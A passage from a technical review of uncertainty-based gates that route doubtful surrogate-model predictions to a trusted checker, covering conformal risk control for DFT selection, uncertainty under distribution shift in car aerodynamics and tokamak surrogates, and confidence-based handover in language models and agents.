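| Gate | Share accepted | Highest error rate the limit allows among accepted answers | Observed error rate among accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitNet, TACR | 88.4% | 11.3% | 0.5% |
| CircuitNet, deep ensemble | 49.5% | 20.2% | 0.2% |
| AhmedML, TACR | 74.3% | 13.5% | 3.2% |
| ShapeNet-Car, deep ensemble | 51.4% | 19.5% | 1.1% |

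One reason for the gap is that a true value outside its interval is often still on the correct side of the limit. On Darcy Flow, about 65% to 80% of TACR's intervals in the range farthest from the limit did not contain the true value, but none of the accepted labels there was wrong.

The surrogates that TACR trained were also fairly accurate without a gate, mislabeling between 1.5% (Darcy Flow) and 9.7% (AhmedML) of inputs. A gate that accepted every answer would therefore have kept the error rate below 10% on all six datasets. So the evidence that these gates catch errors comes from the test results, and the guarantee adds little at this α. Tan and colleagues also recalibrated their models with α as low as 0.02, which generally required more simulations.

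The gate can also meet an overall error limit while failing on every input in some group. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a population with 90% of people in group A and 10% in group B. Intervals that always contain the truth for group A and never for group B have exactly 90% coverage. No method can guarantee coverage for every individual input without further assumptions. If the engineer knows the groups in advance, calibrating each one separately gives a guarantee for each, but requires labelled cases from every group. For an event that occurs in one input in a thousand, finding enough examples could take tens of thousands of checks on random inputs.

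Uddin, Khider and Bauer (2026), in *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*, aim to limit the rate of bad answers among those accepted. Their gate uses only the input to predict whether a simple surrogate will do almost as well as a model that takes more computation. For each possible threshold, they count the bad answers among the calibration cases that the gate would accept, and compute an upper confidence bound on the true rate.

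Such a limit is out of reach if the gate can't separate good answers from bad ones well enough. If a share π of the surrogate's answers is good and at most a share α of the accepted ones may be bad, then

$$\frac{\text{share of good answers accepted}}{\text{share of bad answers accepted}} \ge \frac{(1-\pi)(1-\alpha)}{\pi\,\alpha}$$

In the earlier example of 100 inputs, the gate accepted 77 of 90 right answers and three of ten wrong ones, so it accepted right answers at 2.9 times the rate of wrong ones. To cut the error rate among accepted answers from 3.75% to 1%, it would have to accept right answers at 11 times the rate of wrong ones. No amount of calibration data can achieve this if the uncertainty doesn't rank errors well enough. Uddin and colleagues found that correcting the scale of the gate's probabilities changed the share of inputs accepted by at most 2.5 percentage points.

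Trying many thresholds on the same data makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. The usual remedy is to start with a strict threshold, loosen it in a fixed order and stop at the first failure. Uddin and colleagues cite this principle, but their algorithm starts with the loosest threshold and continues past failures until a threshold passes, so their stated confidence level doesn't follow from the principle.

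*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) explains that a limit on the error rate among accepted answers is harder to prove because that rate is a ratio whose denominator depends on how many answers the gate accepts. Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, offer methods for limiting errors either over all inputs or per accepted answer, and both work with finite samples and any surrogate. They recommend the limit over all inputs for a user with a fixed total budget for errors, and the limit per accepted answer for a user who wants to accept only low-risk cases. Most people who act on individual answers are the second kind of user. The limit per accepted answer is still an average, and it counts a batch in which the gate accepts nothing as having no errors.

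### Limiting the size of the errors

Split conformal prediction limits misses indirectly, through the intervals. Conformal risk control works on the errors themselves. The engineer defines a loss for each case, for example 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. The loss needs a maximum value $B$, and it must never rise when the gate becomes stricter. The method then picks the loosest threshold λ for which

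$$\frac{L_1(\lambda) + \cdots + L_n(\lambda) + B}{n+1} \le \varepsilon$$

where $L_i(\lambda)$ is the loss on calibration case $i$. The expected loss on a new case is then at most ε. The extra $B$ assumes the worst about the new case, so the chosen threshold is at least as strict as the one the engineer would pick after seeing that case's loss too. For that second threshold, exchangeability makes the new case's expected loss equal to the average over all $n+1$ cases, which is at most ε.

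With 99 calibration cases and a 10% limit on misses, the gate may leave errors unchecked in at most nine cases. The limit forces checks only if it is lower than the surrogate's own error rate.

Ryu, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Controlled DFT Selection for Machine-Learned Interatomic Potentials*, use conformal risk control to decide which molecular structures go to DFT and which keep the prediction of a pretrained force field. For each molecule, their loss adds up the energy and force errors over all structures whose predictions are accepted, with a cap on extreme values. At α = 0.30, the expected loss is at most 30% of the average loss on a separate set of molecules when no structures go to DFT. The method could meet that limit with many small errors or a few large ones, so the 30% is not a miss rate.

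Different geometries of the same molecule tend to have similar errors, so they don't count as separate evidence. Ryu and colleagues therefore treat whole molecules as exchangeable and never split a molecule's geometries between calibration and testing.

Ryu and colleagues' own gate uses small neural networks, trained on DFT-labelled examples, to predict the force field's error. Their inputs are 350 numbers describing each structure, such as counts of elements and measures of how closely atoms crowd together, and don't include the force field's uncertainty. Ryu and colleagues compared this predicted error with two committee scores, both based on disagreement among three pretrained force fields. The raw committee uses the disagreement directly, while the supervised committee learns from labelled errors how to weight it. The table gives the average share of structures sent to DFT at α = 0.30,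 over eight combinations of dataset and force field.

| Ranking of the structures | Sent to DFT |
|---|---|
| Random | 71.6% |
| Supervised committee | 67.5% |
| Raw committee | 61.9% |
| Structure-based score | 57.8% |
| Perfect ranking by true error | 54.4% |

All five rankings, even the random one, have the same guarantee. The quality of the ranking determines only how many DFT calculations are needed to meet the limit. The structure-based score closed about four fifths of the gap between random and perfect ranking, and the raw committee closed a little over half. Even a perfect ranking sent more than half the structures to DFT because the errors in some datasets were spread fairly evenly.

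The guarantee depends on the calibration data, and with too few of them the gate sends more to DFT. When Ryu and colleagues left out the extra $B$ and used between 5 and 100 calibration molecules, the loss exceeded the limit in about 52% of trials. With the extra $B$ and ten molecules, it exceeded the limit in 0.9% of trials. But with five molecules the gate sent everything to DFT, and with 100 it still sent 74.6%, compared with 57.8% for the full calibration sets.

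These percentages also leave out the DFT calculations needed to train the score and calibrate the gate. With those included, a single batch of molecules took 1.17 to 2.07 times as much computation as running DFT on the whole batch. The method saves computation only after two to four similar batches.

### Errors that committee members share

Disagreement within a committee of models can't reveal an error that all the models share, because adding the same error to every prediction shifts the average without changing the spread. Suppose three force fields predict energies of 9.9, 10.0 and 10.1 for a structure, and DFT gives 12. The predictions have a standard deviation of less than 0.1, but their average is wrong by 2.

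Shared errors are common here because DFT is a family of methods. Users choose a functional, which approximates how electrons interact, and a basis set, the mathematical functions that represent the electrons. Different choices give different energies and forces. Force fields trained on one version of DFT can agree closely with one another and still differ from the version the user trusts. A Bayesian posterior fitted to the same training data would have the same problem, because those data don't show how the user's version differs.

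Ryu and colleagues found the largest gaps where the versions differed most. Over a range of α values, they measured each score's saving over random ranking as a percentage of the saving a perfect ranking would achieve. On the COMP6 dataset, the structure-based score achieved 82% to 89% and the committees 14% to 27%. The structure-based score can learn shared errors because its training examples include the user's own DFT results.

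Committees did better where the versions nearly matched. On the MACE-OFF23 dataset, the supervised committee reached 76% and 82% with two force fields, compared with 71% and 76% for the structure-based score. The raw committee also did better on one combination where a few catastrophic failures of a single force field made up nearly all the error. The other force fields didn't fail on the same structures, so their predictions clearly differed from the failed ones. The supervised committee did worse than random on that combination, so learning from labels doesn't always help.

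This comparison wasn't controlled, because the MACE-OFF23 molecules were also larger, which may have helped the committees. A score combining structure and disagreement did at least as well as structure alone in all eight combinations, but it requires running three force fields. The structure-based score also did poorly when Ryu and colleagues applied it to a different set of molecules. After recalibration, it achieved on average only 17% of the possible saving, compared with 80% on molecules like those it was trained on.

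### When partial checking makes comparisons worse

Chemists often care more about which of a molecule's possible shapes has the lowest energy than about the energy itself. Replacing only some of the predicted energies with DFT results can make that comparison less accurate.

Suppose shape A has a true energy of 0 and shape B has a true energy of 1, and the force field predicts 5 and 6.2. The predictions are too high by 5 and 5.2, so the errors nearly cancel when the shapes are compared, and A correctly comes out lower. If the gate sends only B to DFT, B's error is removed but A's remains. The chemist then compares 5 for A with 1 for B and picks the wrong shape.

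The force fields' errors on pairs of shapes of the same COMP6 molecule were correlated at 0.92 to 0.96, so most of the error cancelled when the shapes were compared. At α = 0.30, the structure-based gate reduced the average error in energy differences by at least 36% for every combination of dataset and force field. But for all three force fields on COMP6, the gate found the lowest-energy shape less often than the force field did without any DFT. Surrogate-assisted searches run a similar risk when they rank simulated designs against predicted ones, as the "best strategy" does.

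If an engineer puts the comparison into the loss, extra checks can raise the loss, which breaks a condition of conformal risk control. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) shows that without this condition, the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever limit the user sets. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that the guarantee depends on stability, which roughly means that adding or removing one calibration case hardly changes the result. The guarantee can therefore still hold for a loss that sometimes rises with extra checks, if the engineer can establish stability in another way.

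Ryu and colleagues tested two simpler remedies. The first replaces the loss at each threshold with the highest loss at that threshold or any stricter one, so that the loss can no longer rise as the gate gets stricter. The second sends either all the shapes of a molecule to DFT or none of them, so that their errors still cancel. To limit the error in energy differences to 30% of its original average, the first remedy sent 86.1% of structures to DFT and the second sent 79.3%. To limit the chance of picking a wrong shape to 5%, the first sent 61.0% and the second 8.4%. The 8.4% is so low partly because the force field alone met that limit in several of the combinations.

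## Does uncertainty rise when the inputs shift?

Bayesian uncertainty often rises when a surrogate is given inputs unlike its training data, but usually less than the error does. If the inputs stay familiar but the right answers change, the uncertainty doesn't rise until the trusted checker supplies new results. Either change also breaks exchangeability, so a conformal limit set beforehand no longer holds.

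### New inputs and changed answers

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the right answer for each input stays the same. A surrogate trained on sports cars faces this shift when it has to score vans. Setinek, Galletti and colleagues (2026) write the assumption of unchanged answers as $p_S(y|x) = p_T(y|x)$ in *SIMSHIFT*, a benchmark of industrial simulations. Here $S$ is the source of the training data and $T$ is the target setting, where engineers use the surrogate.

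Under concept shift, the correct output for the same input changes. For example, if an engineer replaces a faulty wind-tunnel sensor or switches to a simulation with a better turbulence model, the measured or simulated drag for the same wing changes.

A Gaussian process can respond to covariate shift because its variance formula depends on how far the new design is from the simulated ones. Concept shift does not affect that formula. The same is true of any Bayesian surrogate, since it computes σ from the prior, the training data and the new input. If all three stay the same, the gate makes the same decision, even if the true output for that input has changed.

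New results from the checker don't automatically fix this. Suppose a wind tunnel measured a shape's drag as 10 last year and 12 today, with measurement noise of 0.2. A Gaussian process with fixed settings and a wide prior treats the two as readings of the same quantity. It predicts 11, and its σ falls from 0.20 to 0.14, even though the readings differ by much more than the noise.

The engineer can discard the old results or add the date as an input. If the date is an input, last year's results count as distant, so σ grows as the data age. This turns concept shift into covariate shift, but the engineer has to choose a sensible length scale for time. Someone also has to notice the change first, and a gate makes that harder because it rarely sends familiar inputs to the checker.

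### Why σ can stay low on new inputs

A Gaussian process on learned features can't respond to a difference that the network has discarded. Tangsali, Nabian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* that σ may therefore stay low on an unfamiliar input.

Some methods for improving accuracy on new inputs could make this worse. Setinek and colleagues tested four methods that train a network to represent source and target inputs in similar ways. The best combinations reduced the average error on the target inputs for every network they tried. But this training also tends to remove the difference between source and target representations that a distance-based σ relies on. Setinek and colleagues didn't measure uncertainty, so the size of this side effect is unknown.

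An ensemble's σ measures how much its members' predictions differ, not how far the input is from the training data. Suppose a wing's lift rises in a straight line with its angle to the air flow throughout the training data, then drops at steeper angles because the wing stalls. Five networks trained on this data may all extend the straight line and predict nearly the same lift, so σ is small even though the predictions are far too high. Monte Carlo dropout doesn't measure distance from the training data either.

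A Gaussian process on the raw inputs does account for distance from the data, but standard kernels assume the function varies equally fast everywhere. A length scale that suits drag at low speeds can be much too long near the speed of sound. Far from the data, σ also levels off at the prior standard deviation, which may be much smaller than the error on a new type of shape.

Bayesian averaging can also keep weights that the training data never constrained. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts*, Slavutsky and Blei (2025) describe a model with two input variables, the second of which is always 0.5 in training. The data determine only the sum $b_0 + 0.5\,b_2$, where $b_0$ is the intercept and $b_2$ is the second variable's weight, so any value of $b_2$ fits if $b_0$ compensates.

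With standard normal priors on both coefficients and the sum known exactly, $b_2$ still has a standard deviation of 0.89. This uncertainty doesn't affect predictions while the second variable stays at 0.5, but it adds a standard deviation of 0.89 to them at 1.5 and 2.7 at 3.5. Uncertainty that grows with the shift is the right response for a gate.

Bayesian neural networks can also predict less accurately than ordinary networks when inputs shift, as Izmailov and colleagues showed in 2021 with corrupted images. Some pixels were always black in training, so the weights attached to them kept their random prior values, and noise in those pixels then disturbed the predictions. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks these weights to zero. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that similarly keeps weights small in directions where the training data hardly vary. Both remedies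 protect accuracy against irrelevant noise, but they also reduce the uncertainty a gate would need to send an output to the checker if the new variation mattered.

### From fastbacks to estate cars

Tangsali and colleagues at the chip company NVIDIA tested three uncertainty measures on simulated air flow around cars. They trained surrogates to predict the pressure and the three components of friction at each point on a car's surface. The training set had 3,252 fastbacks, whose roofs slope down to the tail in one line. The test set had 100 new fastbacks, 100 notchbacks (which have a separate boot) and 100 estatebacks (whose roofs continue to a steep rear end).

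All three measures used the same basic network. One replaced its last layer with a Gaussian process, one used Monte Carlo dropout with 20 runs per car, and one was an ensemble of five networks. Tangsali and colleagues then used 100 other fastbacks to fit a correction factor for each predicted quantity, much like κ in the bridge tool. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the simulated value.

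| Method | Fastback | Notchback | Estateback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, raw | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| Dropout, raw | 51.1% | 48.8% | 48.2% |
| Ensemble, raw | 68.1% | 66.2% | 66.6% |
| Gaussian process, rescaled | 94.9% | 92.7% | 91.1% |
| Dropout, rescaled | 94.8% | 93.3% | 92.9% |
| Ensemble, rescaled | 95.4% | 94.7% | 94.7% |

The Gaussian process has good raw coverage mostly because its σ includes a learned estimate of the surrogate's remaining error. The posterior spread is only about a tenth of the total. The dropout network and the ensemble had no such estimate, so their σ needed much larger corrections, by factors of 3.6 to 5.0 for the dropout network and 2.6 to 3.4 for the ensemble.

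Rescaling worked well on new fastbacks for all three methods. On estatebacks, the Gaussian process lost the most coverage and the ensemble lost very little. The Gaussian process's errors there were 1.34 times its rescaled σ (root mean square). If errors of that size followed a normal distribution, labels at the margin rule's cut-off of $U = 2$ would be wrong 6.8% of the time instead of 2.3%.

The next table compares the pressure predictions on each new body style with those on fastbacks. The last column gives the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen car of the new style has a higher average σ than a randomly chosen fastback. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

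| Body style | Method | Change in error | Change in σ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notchback | Gaussian process | +4.5% | +0.1% | 0.51 |
| Notchback | Dropout | +4.9% | −1.2% | 0.45 |
| Notchback | Ensemble | +3.7% | +0.7% | 0.56 |
| Estateback | Gaussian process | +23.5% | +3.9% | 0.72 |
| Estateback | Dropout | +18.3% | +2.9% | 0.65 |
| Estateback | Ensemble | +34.6% | +10.8% | 0.88 |

None of the methods reliably distinguished notchbacks from fastbacks. This matters little for a gate, because the surrogates were almost as accurate on notchbacks. Estatebacks are more worrying, because the percentage increase in error was at least three times that in σ. A correction factor fitted on fastbacks can't fix this, because it multiplies σ by the same amount for every body style.

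The rescaled ensemble kept its coverage on estatebacks even though its pressure error grew by a third. One likely reason is that coverage is averaged over all four predicted quantities, and the pressure predictions worsened much more than the others. Coverage also counts a large miss the same as a small one, while root-mean-square error gives large misses more weight.

Tangsali and colleagues also tested a gate directly by sending the cars with the highest average σ to the solver first. They measured how far the remaining error was from that of a perfect ordering, so a score of zero is ideal. On fastbacks, the Gaussian process scored best, at 0.013, compared with 0.026 for dropout and 0.030 for the ensemble. On estatebacks it scored worst, at 0.037, compared with 0.025 for dropout and 0.023 for the ensemble, although these differences may be due to chance. The researchers describe the overall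 benefit as modest.

Good coverage at each surface point doesn't guarantee a good σ for drag, which is the sum of the pressure and friction forces over the whole car. Errors at neighbouring points largely cancel in the sum if they are independent, but not if they go in the same direction. Computing drag separately for each member of the ensemble gave a σ 15 to 22 times as large as the one from the formula that assumes independence. Neither σ tracked the actual drag errors consistently enough to rank the methods.

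### Steeper angles and unusual crashes

A shift can be easy to detect and still leave the intervals far too narrow. Tangsali and colleagues trained surrogates on air flow around wings at angles between −2.5° and 12.5°, then tested them up to about 2.5° beyond either end of that range. The Gaussian process's posterior spread separated new cases from familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.77 for dropout. But after its total σ was rescaled on familiar angles, the Gaussian process's errors on the new cases were 4.7 times that σ. If errors of that size were normally distributed, a third of labels at $U = 2$ would be wrong.

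Dropout's errors were only 2.0 times its rescaled σ, a ratio that overstates how well it did. Its average prediction error barely changed, from 0.181 to 0.191, because it was already high on familiar angles. The Gaussian process's error rose from 0.085 to 0.150 but was still lower than dropout's on the new angles.

A surrogate can make large errors even on inputs within its training range. In simulated car crashes, Tangsali and colleagues varied the thickness of 33 components and held out seven designs from the same range. In two of the seven, the structure rebounded strongly. The Gaussian process's error was 3.5 times as large on these two as on the other five, but its average σ was the same. Dropout's error was 1.8 times as large, but its rescaled σ was 17% smaller. Seven designs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but here neither σ would have helped a gate pick out the two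 worst cases.

### From one fusion machine to another

Uncertainty responded more strongly in a test on tokamaks, doughnut-shaped fusion machines that confine plasma with magnetic fields. A tall, narrow plasma can drift up or down into the wall, and the control system needs the drift's growth rate. *Physics Attention Transformer Surrogate for Rapid Vertical Instability Growth Rate Prediction* (Kumar, Clauser and colleagues, 2026) presents a surrogate that predicts this rate in 35 milliseconds, while the solver takes about three minutes.

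The data consisted of 10,162 plasma states from experiments on Alcator C-Mod and 8,734 synthetic scenarios for SPARC, a more powerful machine. The same solver computed the growth rates for both, so the tests measure how well the surrogate matches the solver, not how well it predicts SPARC's real behaviour.

Without rescaling, the 95% intervals from an ensemble of five surrogates trained on both machines contained the solver's value in 94.1% of C-Mod cases and 92.3% of SPARC cases. Coverage fell to 88.7% in the most extreme SPARC cases, which had very tall plasmas or very high pressure. The car ensemble's coverage was 68% before rescaling. Part of the difference arises because Kumar and colleagues made their intervals 42% wider than the usual 1.96σ to allow for having only five members.

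The ensemble's σ also ranked errors well. The average error was 3.1 per second in the least uncertain quarter of cases and 18.3 in the most uncertain quarter. Across all cases, σ tended to rise with distance from the centre of the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.73.

In a harder test, Kumar and colleagues applied the surrogate trained only on C-Mod to SPARC cases whose main plasma parameters overlapped with C-Mod's. They compared it with a surrogate trained on both machines.

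| | Trained on C-Mod only | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|
| Average error (per second) | 18.7 | 8.1 |
| Average σ (per second) | 24.3 | 7.6 |
| Cases with σ more than twice the validation average | 67% | 12% |

When the surrogate was trained without SPARC data, its error on SPARC cases rose by a factor of 2.3 and σ rose by a factor of 3.2. A gate with a threshold of twice the average validation σ would still have accepted a third of the SPARC cases, though some of those predictions may have been accurate.

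Kumar and colleagues also found that, when trained on both machines, the surrogate failed to flag 5.8% of SPARC cases with a growth rate above 100 per second. In 11% of these dangerous misses, σ was less than 1.8 times the validation average. A gate with that threshold would therefore still miss about six in every thousand fast-growing cases. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the surrogate can't be the only safety barrier.

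The solver is also too slow to check outputs during operation, because control decisions must be made within tens of milliseconds. For doubtful cases, Kumar and colleagues suggest conservative control or independent monitoring, and running the solver only when there is time.

### A prior that depends on the new input

Slavutsky and Blei propose changing the prior for each new input. They argue that a new input leaves the standard posterior unchanged and so "does not affect the predictive uncertainty". That conclusion is too strong, because their two-variable example shows that the spread of predictions can vary between inputs even when the distribution of the weights is fixed. Still, that spread is often too small, and their prior is meant to widen it where the training data provide little information.

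For a yes-or-no outcome, the prior for weights θ is proportional to

$$p_*(1-p_*)\prod_{i=1}^{N} p_i(1-p_i)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of "yes" that the weights give at training input $i$, and $p_*$ is the one they give at the new input. The factor $p_*(1-p_*)$ is 0.25 for weights that give 50% at the new input, but only about 0.01 for weights that give 99%. The prior thus reduces the influence of weights that are very confident about the new input.

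Suppose two sets of weights fit the training data equally well, but one gives 99% at the new input and the other gives 50%. Their average is about 75% if they count equally, and the adaptive prior's extra factor lowers it to 52%. But if every set of weights that fits the data gives 99%, the factor is the same for all of them and cancels out. The adaptive prior can therefore raise uncertainty only where sets of weights that fit the data give different predictions.

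In practice, Slavutsky and Blei adapt only the network's last layer. A second network takes the new input's features and outputs a distribution over the last layer's weights, so a shift that doesn't show up in the features can't raise the uncertainty.

The second network needs examples of shifted inputs to learn from. Slavutsky and Blei create them by drawing many small random samples from the training data, some of which differ from the full dataset by chance. They prove that with enough samples, at least one will probably resemble the future inputs. The proof assumes that all but a small share of the future inputs fall in regions the training data cover. It would apply to a fleet with more of a rare type of fastback, but not to a first encounter with estatebacks.

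Slavutsky and Blei's results are promising but provide little evidence about gates that send doubtful outputs to a checker. In a synthetic test with the middle of the input range missing from the training data, their method had a calibration error of 0.011, compared with 0.018 for the best of three alternatives. It was also the most accurate method in six image tests. However, on real data they measured only accuracy or prediction error, not calibration, and their image training sets already contained 10% of the shifted type.

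### Testing on a deliberate shift

An engineer can test how σ responds to a shift by creating one on purpose. Setinek and colleagues' benchmark shows how to design such a test. For each of four tasks, experts chose the most important input parameter, such as how much a rolling mill reduces the thickness of a metal slab. The surrogate trains on one range of that parameter and predicts results in another. The target range differs increasingly from the training range across the easy, medium and hard versions.

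The increase in error varied greatly. The following figures are for the medium shift, before any adaptation, and use the network with the lowest target error on each task.

| Task | Error on familiar inputs | Error on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Hot rolling | 0.024 | 0.261 |
| Sheet metal forming | 0.067 | 0.072 |
| Electric motor | 0.059 | 0.057 |
| Heatsink | 0.428 | 0.490 |

The choice of network mattered too. The network that did best on sheet metal and motors did worst on hot rolling, where its error rose from 0.028 to 0.939. Setinek and colleagues warn that differences in the input parameters can be a misleading measure of how hard a shift is. The difference in simulated results between the two ranges was a better measure, but calculating it requires the checker's answers.

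To test a gate, the engineer would also record σ and check whether it grows at least as fast as the error. Tangsali and colleagues recommend separate data for choosing the model, calibrating it, testing it on familiar inputs and testing it on the expected shifts. An engineer who has fastbacks and notchbacks could hold out the notchbacks, but the result might be too optimistic for estatebacks. The test shift should be at least as large as the one the engineer expects in use.

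### Recalibrating with fresh labels

Once shifted inputs arrive, the engineer can run the checker on a random sample of them and refit the correction factor. If errors are roughly normal, a factor based on 50 independent cases has a standard error of about 10%. For the estatebacks, that would be enough to show that the Gaussian process's σ needed to be about a third larger. Each car counts as one case, because the thousands of surface points on it share many of the same errors. Tangsali and colleagues fitted their factors only on fastbacks, so they didn't test how well recalibration on estatebacks would work.

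Multiplying σ by a new factor corrects only its average scale. The rescaled Gaussian process needed a further factor of about 1.21 for notchbacks and 1.34 for estatebacks, so a single factor for a mixture of the two would be slightly wrong for both. Rescaling also wouldn't help with the two unusual crashes, because σ was no larger for them than for the other designs.

Fresh labels can also improve the surrogate, as the SPARC data did for the tokamak surrogate. The engineer then needs another set of labels for calibration. If the right answers have also changed, the engineer needs to remove the old training data or label it by date before retraining.

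### How far to trust a ranking of methods

The ensemble kept its coverage best on the cars, but this doesn't show that ensembles are the best choice for every shift. In *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained six methods on 50 random training sets of each size from five datasets. They scored each method on how well its predicted distribution matched the true values, then computed the probability that one method was better than another on average. The table gives the probability that Monte Carlo dropout was better than an ensemble.

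| Dataset | 50 training examples | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Energy use of buildings | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.02 | – |
| Concrete strength | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.95 |
| Robot arm | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Yacht resistance | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |

Dropout was almost certainly better on the robot arm data and almost certainly worse on the yacht data. On the energy data, the ranking of the methods reversed between 100 and 200 examples. Even a clear difference in averages may not show up in a single comparison. On the synthetic data with 50 examples, dropout was almost certainly better on average, but a new experiment would have had only a 72% chance of showing that advantage.

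These tests used small networks, at most 500 training examples and no shifted inputs, so they don't directly contradict rankings from large studies of shift. Zhan and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues in which ensembles consistently did best as the shift increased. The car results partly agree, but the order of the methods depended on the measure. The Gaussian process was best at ranking errors within each car for all three body styles, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.73, compared with 0.55 to 0.57 for the other two methods. In the crash simulations, dropout ranked errors better than the Gaussian process.

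Tangsali and colleagues trained the Gaussian process and the dropout network on the car data with three random seeds each, and their main conclusions held. The differences between those two methods are therefore unlikely to be due to chance in training, but the methods could rank differently for another product or another shift. An engineer choosing between methods needs to compare them on the shift expected in use, with enough independent cases to tell a real difference from noise.

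## Does the gate work for language models and AI agents?

On most tasks, a language model's uncertainty separates its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance, so a gate can also reduce the number of calls to the trusted checker for language models. The checker is often the weaker part of the system. It is usually a larger language model, and it makes more mistakes on the doubtful inputs it receives than it would on inputs overall.

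### What a token probability measures

A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. For a prompt $x$ and an answer made of the tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_L$, multiplying these gives the probability of the whole answer:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p(y_i \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

The probability a language model assigns to an answer is the probability that it would write that particular text, not the posterior probability that the answer is right. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia. One model splits its probability evenly between "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra", so each wording gets only 50% even though both name the same city. Another model gives 95% to "Sydney" because that mistake was common in its training text.

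Reasoning can also make a wrong answer look certain. If a model makes an arithmetic error while working through a problem, its final answer repeats the wrong result, and the tokens of that answer can have probabilities close to 1.

Engineers still use these probabilities as measures of doubt because they are available at no extra cost. The table lists the common scores.

| Score | How a program computes it | What can go wrong |
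|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | Adds up $-\log p$ over the answer's tokens | Long answers look doubtful |
| Perplexity | Averages $-\log p$ per token | One doubtful word hardly counts in a long answer |
| Mean token entropy | Averages the spread of the next-token probabilities | Several good wordings count as doubt |
| Agreement between samples | Draws several answers and compares their meanings | Every sample can contain the same mistake |
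| Stated confidence | Asks the model how sure it is | The number is just more generated text |

The first score drops sharply as answers get longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a 20-token answer 0.12, but both have the same perplexity.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) tested token probability and stated confidence on a judging task where GPT-4 Turbo predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Both scores were overconfident, with an average gap of about 22 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. The AUROC, here the probability that a correct verdict has higher confidence than an incorrect one, was 0.64 for token probability and 0.55 for stated confidence.

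Newer models do much better, at least on some tasks. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *JEV-as-a-Judge*, asked GPT-6 Astra for a probability with each verdict and measured an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.91 on three benchmarks. As with engineering surrogates, rescaling can't fix a poor ranking, for reasons Rabanser (2025) explains in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.

A gate can also send a question to the checker only when the model declines to answer it. Such a gate depends on how often the model guesses instead of declining when it can't answer correctly. Suppose two models each fail to answer 30 of 100 questions correctly. If one guesses on 60% of those 30 questions and the other on 5%, the gate misses 18 wrong answers from the first model and one or two from the second. Engineers therefore need to retest the gate when they change models.

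### Two kinds of Bayesian posterior

A posterior over the billions of weights in a large language model takes too much computation. Engineers can instead freeze the model and train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, on the task. They approximate the posterior over the adapter's weights, draw several adapters from it and compare their answers. Disagreement between the answers suggests that more training examples could settle the question, so it is a form of epistemic uncertainty. But every draw shares the frozen weights, so a mistake from the original training, such as "Sydney", will probably appear in all of them, just as committees of force fields can share an error.

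The other option is a posterior over success itself. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, describes a small model that hands a task to a larger one while it is still writing. After $t$ tokens, $B_t$ is the probability that the finished answer will be right, and each new token updates it:

$$\log\frac{B_t}{1-B_t} = \log\frac{\pi}{1-\pi} + \sum_{s=1}^{t} \log\frac{f_1(e_s)}{f_0(e_s)}$$

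Here $\pi$ is the share of tasks that the small model usually solves, and $e_s$ is a signal at token $s$, such as the entropy. The functions $f_1$ and $f_0$ give the probability of that signal in runs that succeed and in runs that fail. Engineers estimate both from labelled runs. If $\pi$ is 60%, one signal that is twice as common in failing runs as in successful ones lowers $B_t$ to 43%, and a second lowers it to 27%.

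Once the answer is complete, the small model should hand over if

$$B_T < q - \frac{\gamma}{L}$$

where $q$ is the larger model's chance of success, $\gamma$ is the cost of handing over and $L$ is the cost of a wrong answer. With $q = 0.9$ and a handover cost of 15% of the cost of an error, the threshold is 0.75. Earlier on, the best threshold also depends on the cost of writing more tokens and on how much they are likely to reveal.

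The update assumes that the signals are independent once the outcome is known. But neighbouring tokens are closely related, so the sum counts much of the same evidence several times and makes $B_t$ too extreme.

Shaikh tested a simpler version on 257 programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model handing over to one with 7 billion. This version replaced the sum with a logistic regression on running averages of the signals, so the test evaluated a learned success predictor, not the Bayesian update. The predictor's AUROC rose from 0.51 early in the answer to 0.76 at the end. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer. Accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%, compared with 80.9% for the larger model alone.

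The two models together generated 2% fewer tokens than the small model did alone, because the small model, when paired, abandoned many failing answers early. But this comparison counts tokens from both models equally, even though a token from the larger model takes much more computation.

A simulation in the same paper shows how the method fails. Shaikh gave some failing runs the same signals as successful ones. When 30% of failures looked like successes, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The handover rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the gate could detect fewer of the errors.

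### Handing over one action at a time

An agent chooses a series of actions, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, built a gate for such agents, which works like this:

1. The small model reads the task and the history so far, and writes out its reasoning.
2. It chooses an action, and the program computes an uncertainty score from the action's token probabilities.
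3. If the score is below a threshold, the agent carries out the action.
4. Otherwise the large model reasons from scratch and chooses an action, which the agent carries out without further checks.

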